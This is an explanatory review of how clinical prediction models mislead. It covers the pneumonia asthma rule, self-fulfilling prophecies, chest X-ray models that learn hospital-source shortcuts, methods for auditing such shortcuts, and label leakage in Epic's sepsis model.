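The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve that converts one input into points added to or subtracted from the total. Because each curve depends on one input, a reader can plot it and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. The researchers also included ten terms that each combine two inputs, and displayed these as heat maps. The full model had 56 terms and, on these data, was no less accurate than random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was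 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

*GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool for editing such models by hand. In the model it describes, asthma contributes −0.2 points. If a patient's other terms add up to −2.1, the predicted risk is 10.9% without asthma and 9.1% with it. A doctor can delete the asthma term, which raises the predicted risk for the patient with asthma to 10.9% and leaves every other term unchanged.

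Deleting the asthma term makes asthma neutral in the model, which may still underestimate these patients' risk. In the example of 1,000 patients, deletion would raise their predicted risk from 5% to the overall average of 9.5%, still less than half of their 20% risk at home. A correct term would have to add about 0.87 to the log-odds of that average. The hospital could not estimate this number from its records, because every asthma patient in them received intensive care.

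In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is unsafe until an expert can understand and edit it. For that, the model's inputs must be few enough to read, and each must have a meaning the expert can recognise, unlike the individual pixels of an X-ray. The 2015 paper also describes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. It shows the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than the whole model.

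The expert must also know that a pattern is wrong. The new pneumonia model rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive treatment explained both. The 1990s team had not noticed either problem, even though it had readable models and included doctors. Other patterns are harder to judge, such as a jump in predicted risk at about age 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently, or perhaps by chance. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers working with a physician smoothed out this jump. They had much less reason to be confident about that edit than about the one for asthma.

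### Correlated inputs

Removing a visible rule may leave the same information in other inputs. The pneumonia records also listed wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of the patient's existing conditions, including asthma. If the model's terms for these inputs captured some of asthma's apparent benefit, deleting the asthma term would leave that part in the model.

*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) shows this with artificial data. When the researchers gave an additive model an input and a mirror-image copy of it, the model split the signal almost equally between the two, so deleting one term would have removed only about half of the effect.

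Editing a finished model at least doesn't make the problem worse, whereas removing asthma from the inputs and retraining can shift more of the signal to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that retraining with different inputs changes the remaining curves. The editing tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* helps by showing users which inputs are correlated with the one they are changing, but users still have to decide what to do about them. Developers can also test the edited model directly by comparing its predictions for asthma patients with those for otherwise similar patients. If it still predicts lower risk for the asthma patients, some of the signal remains.

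### Predictions that help make themselves true

If the hospital in the example had sent its asthma patients home, the patients the model rated safest would have died most often. Anyone checking the outcomes would have seen the error, but only after those deaths. In other cases, acting on a prediction harms patients and makes the model look more accurate.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients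 it would have helped.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive six months with it and 20 without it. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The table compares this with the asthma example and with a third invented case, in which doctors start giving an effective drug to high-risk patients.

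| Decision based on the model | Deaths per 100 patients affected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Send asthma patients home | 5 before, 20 after | 0.53 before, 0.45 after |
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 60 before, 80 after | 0.60 before, 0.71 after |
| Give a new drug to high-risk patients | 20 before, 10 after | 0.60 before, 0.50 after |

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful radiotherapy policy and might abandon the useful drug policy.

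Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the radiotherapy result does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Suppose a treatment helps both patients with good predicted outcomes and patients with poor ones, and a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only the first group. The policy harms the untreated patients, yet the model's AUROC stays the same or rises. This holds however accurate the model was beforehand, so a good result at external validation does not rule out the harm. The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. The paper contains no data from real patients, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

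Calibration is more sensitive to such changes, but it worsens whether the model harms patients or helps them. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. In the drug example, it predicts 20% mortality, but only 10% die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after deployment only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. As in Perdomo and colleagues' example, retraining on the new outcomes would restore calibration, but the patients with fast-growing tumours would still go without useful treatment.

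Such a policy can also prevent doctors from discovering that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, the hospital will collect no evidence that newer machines could save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even if it does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the forecast, and no one can tell whether the forecast was right.

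Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed the same design for the pneumonia models in 1997. Such a trial directly measures whether using a model helps patients, which neither the AUROC nor calibration can do. But a trial of the unedited pneumonia model would have exposed asthma patients to the danger it was meant to detect. Researchers found that danger by reading the model's rules, before any doctor had acted on them.

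## Chest X-ray models that read the source of the image

Doctors on the pneumonia project could question the asthma rule because the model's inputs had names. An X-ray model's inputs are pixels, often about 50,000 of them, so researchers have to find out indirectly what it uses, for example by testing it on another hospital's images or altering part of an image. They have repeatedly found models that use traces of an image's source (the hospital, department or collection it came from). These traces predict illness when some sources supply far more sick patients than others.

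### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for external validation. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the 42,396 Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the 112,120 NIH images and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana. The researchers give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's higher rate. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled its images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

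The table gives the AUROC of each model on each set of test images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly 73% of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the images and ranked every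 Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

In Indiana the pooled model scored 0.815, higher than either single-hospital model, so pooling did no visible harm to its performance there. However, the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.89. Anyone who had seen only the 0.931 would have expected the model to perform much better in a new hospital than it did.

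The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, the network attributed an average of about 36 squares per image to the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

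A hospital that builds a model only for its own use has the same problem on a smaller scale. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing the department could help a model predict pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

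### Changing the link between hospital and illness

These results show that the pooled model could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall. They changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals, and trained a model on each set. The second column below shows the AUROC from using the hospital alone to predict pneumonia in each set.

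| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Model, at the training hospitals | Model, in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart in either direction, scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so the exact size of each fall is unreliable, but the gap between the training-hospital and Indiana scores is statistically clear in all four unequal sets. Since the design held the hospitals, the number of patients and the overall pneumonia rate constant, the best explanation is that the models used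 the hospital as a shortcut whenever it helped predict pneumonia.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups wanted to detect the disease on chest X-rays but had few images of infected patients. They typically took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The confounding was weaker in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, where the hospital was a strong but imperfect predictor of the diagnosis.

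The paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, follows the usual method. The positive images were 408 X-rays that a public online collection had gathered from scientific articles and websites. The negative images were the 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. For external validation, the researchers assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

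DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups usually publish instructions for building a model rather than the model itself, and that one set of instructions can produce a range of models. Because the team could not simply test the published models, it trained and audited hundreds of versions of a representative design.

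The models did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. If performance means the margin over guessing, this would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.74. Models trained on the Spanish data also scored highly on held-out images and poorly on the other dataset. The researchers had expected these models to do better because all the Spanish images came from one region, but the positive and negative images came from separate collections made at different times.

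DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler models, which might have been less able to pick up obscure cues, showed as large a fall. The researchers also considered whether the labels meant different things. Images chosen for scientific articles probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, performance still fell.

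### What the COVID-19 models used

To find the cues, the researchers first made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted left and right markers, arrows that journals had added to published figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these four features to look for COVID-19.

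A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch over a shoulder might reflect the bone, its position in the frame or the brightness of the picture. The researchers therefore trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These redrawn images, called counterfactuals, show how the same X-ray might have looked with the opposite diagnosis. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models reliably gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis.

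Each redrawn image contained many changes at once, so this result could not show which of them mattered. The researchers tested two cues separately, using hand edits that left the lungs untouched. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left and right markers. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

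These models probably had little influence on patients. In a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether this was for treating patients or only for research. The pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues were research models for a simulated screening task. In both cases, researchers found the shortcuts before any hospital is known to have relied on the models.

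### When a second hospital shares the shortcut

External validation exposed the problem in both studies, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that it is not enough on its own. The same shortcut can work at a second hospital, as it could with the asthma rule. The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both their datasets. If infected patients are more often men in both places, a model that recognises men will keep some of its accuracy. The models did use the patient's position in the frame, which also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

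They conclude from this that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared in the new dataset and shared shortcuts supplied some of the rest. They measured the drop, but the contribution of shared shortcuts is less certain. They showed that shared cues were available and that the models responded to one of them, but they did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy depended on those cues.

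Some shortcuts could let a model pass external validation almost anywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube is a form of label leakage, like the surgeons' ink on skin lesions. Suppose 70 of every 100 X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show such a tube. A model that only detects tubes will find 70% of the cases at the hospital that trained it and at every other hospital with the same practice. It will find none in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

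The result of a test can also depend on which outside hospital is available. The model trained on NIH images did significantly worse at Mount Sinai, as did the Mount Sinai model at the NIH, but neither model's performance fell by a statistically significant amount in Indiana. If Zech and colleagues had tested only in Indiana, they might have reported that both models worked well elsewhere. A drop in performance is also hard to interpret, because the new hospital may label its images differently.

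### Testing for a suspected cue

A developer who suspects that the source matters, and who has a record of where each image came from, can start by training a network to predict the source and scoring it on held-out images. The developer then calculates how well the source alone would predict the illness, as Zech and colleagues did when they obtained 0.861. The source is an unlikely shortcut if illness is equally common in every source or if no network can tell the sources apart. The test misses cues that nobody recorded, such as the scanner within a hospital, and cues unrelated to the source, such as the chest tube. It also examines only the images, not the diagnostic model.

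Masking removes a whole region of the image. A program outlines the lungs and blanks everything else, which removes tokens, text and arrows, and the developer trains and tests a new model on what remains. Training a new model is important because one that has never seen a blanked image may fail on it simply because it looks strange. Developers can also blank the lungs instead, to see how much a model can predict from the rest of the image. Another test removes the image altogether, but this is more common for models that answer written questions.

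Masking everything outside the lungs does not remove cues inside them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describe earlier COVID-19 work in which a model trained only on lung tissue scored almost perfectly but did not generalize to real clinical data. They suspected that the model relied on contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software, and affect the whole image. Saliency maps are little help because a map that highlights the lungs looks the same whether the model has detected disease or a particular level of contrast.

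Altering one cue while keeping the anatomy the same comes closest to a direct test of reliance. The marker swap, a contrastive test, is an example of this method. The tester changes a chosen cue in an otherwise identical image, records how the model's output changes, and compares that with the effect of equally large edits elsewhere. Without this comparison, the tester could mistake a general sensitivity to tampering for reliance on the marker. One or two images are not enough to show how often the model depends on the cue, and the method covers only cues that someone has thought of and can edit convincingly.

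Zhang and colleagues trained networks they call detectives to recognize differences in contrast and sharpness. For the contrast detective, they took 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, split them randomly into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. The network learned to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, it could succeed only by learning the difference in contrast. They trained the sharpness detective in the same way.

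Each detective had to pass two checks before use. The first used COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months. A detective should not have been able to separate these two groups, and the detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second check, the researchers gave the two groups different contrast or sharpness, and the corresponding detective separated them perfectly.

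The researchers then applied the detectives to COVIDx, a public collection from the initiative behind COVID-Net. Although neither had been trained on anything about COVID-19, the sharpness detective separated the positive and negative images with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues call these three free of the shortcuts, which slightly overstates the result. A score of 0.56 with a margin of 0.01 differs from 0.5, so the result rules out a large difference in contrast but not a small one.

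The same team trained a COVID-19 model on each of two datasets and tested both on the three medical collections.

| Training images | Held-out AUROC | AUROC on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A hospital choosing by held-out score would have bought the COVIDx model, which was barely better than guessing on data from elsewhere. The comparison does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the failure, because COVIDx may contain other, undetected shortcuts. It does support the advice DeGrave and Janizek gave Physics World, that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative images. The proportions also matter, because Mount Sinai and the NIH each supplied both kinds and the difference in their pneumonia rates still created a shortcut.

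### Information a model holds and information it uses

Several of these tests show that an image contains a recoverable cue. Researchers often also try to recover the cue from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final answer. They train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the hospital from those numbers. As with age in the skin-disease model, a successful probe shows that the diagnostic model has kept the information, but the diagnosis may not depend on it.

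Suppose the representation has just two numbers: *a*, which measures cloudiness in the lungs, and *h*, which is +1 for Mount Sinai and −1 for the NIH. One model scores pneumonia as 2*a* and another as 2*a* + 3*h*. A probe will recover the hospital perfectly from either model's representation, but changing the hospital affects only the second model's score, by 6 points. Only a test that changes *h*, or the link between *h* and illness, can distinguish the two models.

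The experiment with equal pneumonia rates is consistent with this. Those images carried the same hospital markings as the rest, but the hospital no longer helped to predict pneumonia, and the model performed about equally well in Indiana. Delzer and Bender (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their model was supposed to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles in microscope images from their layers of cells, but it relied partly on their size. They retrained only the final layer, using equal numbers of large and small follicles at each stage of maturity. Average accuracy across the four combinations of size and maturity rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The retraining did not change the representation, so a probe for size would have given the same result before and after. The test set had only about 150 images,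 so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A model cannot use information that its representation lacks, so a probe that fails to find a cue can be more informative than one that succeeds, although a weak probe may have missed the cue. Some methods therefore try to separate the cue from the signs of disease inside the network. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of these methods, partly on chest X-rays with the patient's sex as a confounder for fluid around the lungs. The methods helped when the spurious correlation in the training data was strong, and worked best when combined with rebalancing the data. The study also found differences between the models' representations that did not show up in their classification scores, so an audit can benefit from both probes and performance tests.

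### Finding cues nobody suspected

Most of these methods can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects. At Mount Sinai, nobody had considered the reversed emergency images as a possible shortcut until a network proved able to identify the department. Saliency maps and counterfactual images are more open-ended, but someone has to look through them, and Janizek told the Allen School that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays when its problems would show only across many.

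Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a saliency map for every image in a large set and groups similar maps together. A person then inspects each group and decides whether the model is reaching its answers in a sensible way. In principle, images that the model classifies by a hospital's logo should stand out as a group, even if nobody knew the logo was there.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images and an irrelevant feature closely tied to the correct answer. In some versions, that feature was misleading in just 2% of the images. One task was to find breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides had different colour casts. The uncorrected model was 99% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance as the training images, but 55.3% accurate on a balanced test set.

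SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial images of squares, where the irrelevant feature was background brightness. It did much worse with subtler features, and the researchers could not get usable results for four of the nine dataset versions. In the tissue images, it grouped pictures by whether a black bar covered part of them, which obscured the difference in colour. In photographs of faces, where the researchers had tied hair colour to gender, it often grouped them by background colour.

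SpRAy can therefore reveal cues that nobody suspected, but it can also miss one that badly distorts the model's predictions. Its successes also depended on the researchers drawing the groups by eye after trying many settings, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable results. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same. None of their datasets contained chest X-rays. A hospital with a large archive would have more exceptional cases for the method to work with, so SpRAy could perform better there.

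*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for locating a suspected shortcut within images. It compares saliency maps from three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict the suspected attribute (such as sex), and one trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. Regions that matter to both the audited model and the attribute model, after allowing for the balanced model, are probably where the shortcut lies. The method then groups images with similar patterns. Tests on five datasets, including chest X-rays, found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates that an average over all images would have hidden. An auditor could use the groups to decide which images to inspect first. But the method needs a named attribute and labels for it, so it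 can find a known cue in an unexpected location but can't find an unknown cue.

Correcting a shortcut has proved somewhat easier than discovering one, at least in experiments. The most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison generates counterfactual images, and an expert judges whether each edit changes the correct diagnosis. If the model changes its diagnosis but the expert does not, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The method requires no list of suspected cues, and it gave the highest average accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions. In one version of the cancer task, it raised accuracy on the balanced test from 55.3% to 78.7%. In another, where the colour cast was misleading for only one of the two classes, accuracy stayed at 75.4% overall and fell from 42.1% to 36.2% in the group with the lowest accuracy.

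These experiments also used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of the expert. A hospital would need a specialist to judge four edited images for every original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of this size. It would then have to decide whether the correction had worked, which is difficult when nearly all the available images contain the same spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had as few as two images in the groups where the cue gave the wrong answer, so one image could change a group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points.

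## The Epic sepsis model

The tests and drugs listed in an electronic health record can reveal what a doctor already suspects, like the chest tube in an X-ray. A model that uses these records can seem to predict an illness when it has only detected that suspicion. Researchers have examined this problem closely in a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the American market for hospital record systems.

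Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the signs are hard to tell from those of other illnesses. A model could help by alerting doctors to patients they do not yet suspect have it.

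### Adoption before independent tests

The first version of Epic's model is a penalised logistic regression, which means that training penalises large weights to limit how closely the model fits quirks of its training cases. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets, and Epic recommends one between 5 and 8.

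To train the model, Epic counted past patients as having sepsis if a hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Training on this target favours a model that relies on doctors' behaviour, because doctors who suspect sepsis often order several tests and treatments in quick succession, and the first order predicts the next.

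University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017. By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's own documents reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The first independent validation appeared in June 2021, when many hospitals were already using the model's alerts.

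An earlier paper co-written by an Epic employee, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used. But its timing was a warning sign, as it reached the alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test. Lactate builds up when organs get too little oxygen, and doctors often measure it because they suspect sepsis. The researchers noted that the model did not run in emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

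### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). About one in eight of these, 843, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 843 patients were not already receiving timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, describes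 a false alarm. A patient with a worsening lung disease was breathless and had a rapid heartbeat, and the software warned of sepsis two or three times a day.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. With a higher threshold, the model would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more sepsis cases. Its AUROC would have been the same, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, but that would be true only if staff had followed up thousands of other alerts with equal care.

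The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted patients who met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria, or who had a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of one another, rather than relying on billing codes alone. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The Michigan test differed from Epic's in the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing, so it could not show which of these had lowered the AUROC.

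### Scores from before anyone suspected sepsis

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) kept the hospital and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only which scores they counted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

For each sepsis case, the researchers recorded when the patient first met the clinical criteria and when a clinician first ordered a lactate test, a blood culture (a check for microbes in the blood), antibiotics or intravenous fluids. Any of these orders suggests that the clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria, partly because American quality rules reward hospitals for treating sepsis early.

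The researchers rated each hospitalisation by its highest score before a cut-off, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. Suppose a patient's score peaks at 4 before a doctor orders a blood culture at 1:00 p.m., reaches 7 before the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 1:45 p.m., and reaches 30 later in the stay. The patient is rated 30 with the latest cut-off, 7 with a cut-off at 1:45 p.m. and 4 with a cut-off at 1:00 p.m. With an alert threshold of 6, the first two tests count the case as caught by the model, though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

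| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The result in the first row is above the range Epic reported, but it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The result in the second row closely matches the 2021 result. In the third row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which is about the rate in the whole group, so a hospital could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

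Label leakage would produce this pattern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. A model that gives a high score to patients with an antibiotic order and a low score to the rest will have an AUROC of 0.87 at discharge. Before any orders, it gives every patient the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. Like the asthma rule, this model would pass a held-out test, and it would pass external validation wherever doctors recognise sepsis equally well. It would fail if doctors came to trust it and waited for an alert before ordering antibiotics, because it gives a high score only after an order.

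Kamran and colleagues also repeated the test with each kind of order separately. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they counted only scores from before a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It fell less, to 0.61, with scores from before an order for fluids. That comparison is less informative because doctors ordered fluids in only 29% of sepsis cases, and usually at about the time the patient met the criteria.

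### Leakage or too little data

A model that did not use doctors' behaviour might also do worse earlier in a patient's stay, when it has less information and the illness is less advanced. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

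First, they divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on scores from before the first sign of suspicion than on scores from before the criteria were met, so a shortage of data does not seem to explain the whole drop in performance. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew, which suggests that the shortage explains some of the drop.

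Second, they built a simple baseline that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of suspicion, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the baseline's fall of 0.09 measures the difficulty of predicting earlier, it accounts for more than half of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from clinicians' orders. The estimate could be too low, because nurses' assessments may also reflect a suspicion of sepsis, and treatment changes vital signs.

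Rating patients by their highest score may also have contributed. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, by which time the software had produced about 15 scores for each patient. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores if all of them counted. The highest of 258 scores tends to exceed the highest of 15 even if the patients are equally ill. This would lower the AUROC of both models and may be why Epic's fell slightly below 0.5.

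The evidence that Epic's model gave Michigan's doctors no useful early warning is therefore stronger than the evidence that leakage was the main reason. Kamran and colleagues suspected that using antibiotics as an input was partly to blame, but they did not isolate its effect. A hospital could measure this effect by deleting antibiotic orders from old records and recalculating the scores. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the model's full formula, so they could also look up the weight on antibiotics, as the pneumonia team could with the weight on asthma.

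### Differences between hospitals

The first version's accuracy varied a good deal between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan summary, describes a 2023 comparison of nine hospitals that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

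Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained separate results for the nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where 4% to 5% did. Sicker patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank, so this variation is not further evidence of leakage. Because results vary between hospitals, a hospital cannot infer its own result from an average.

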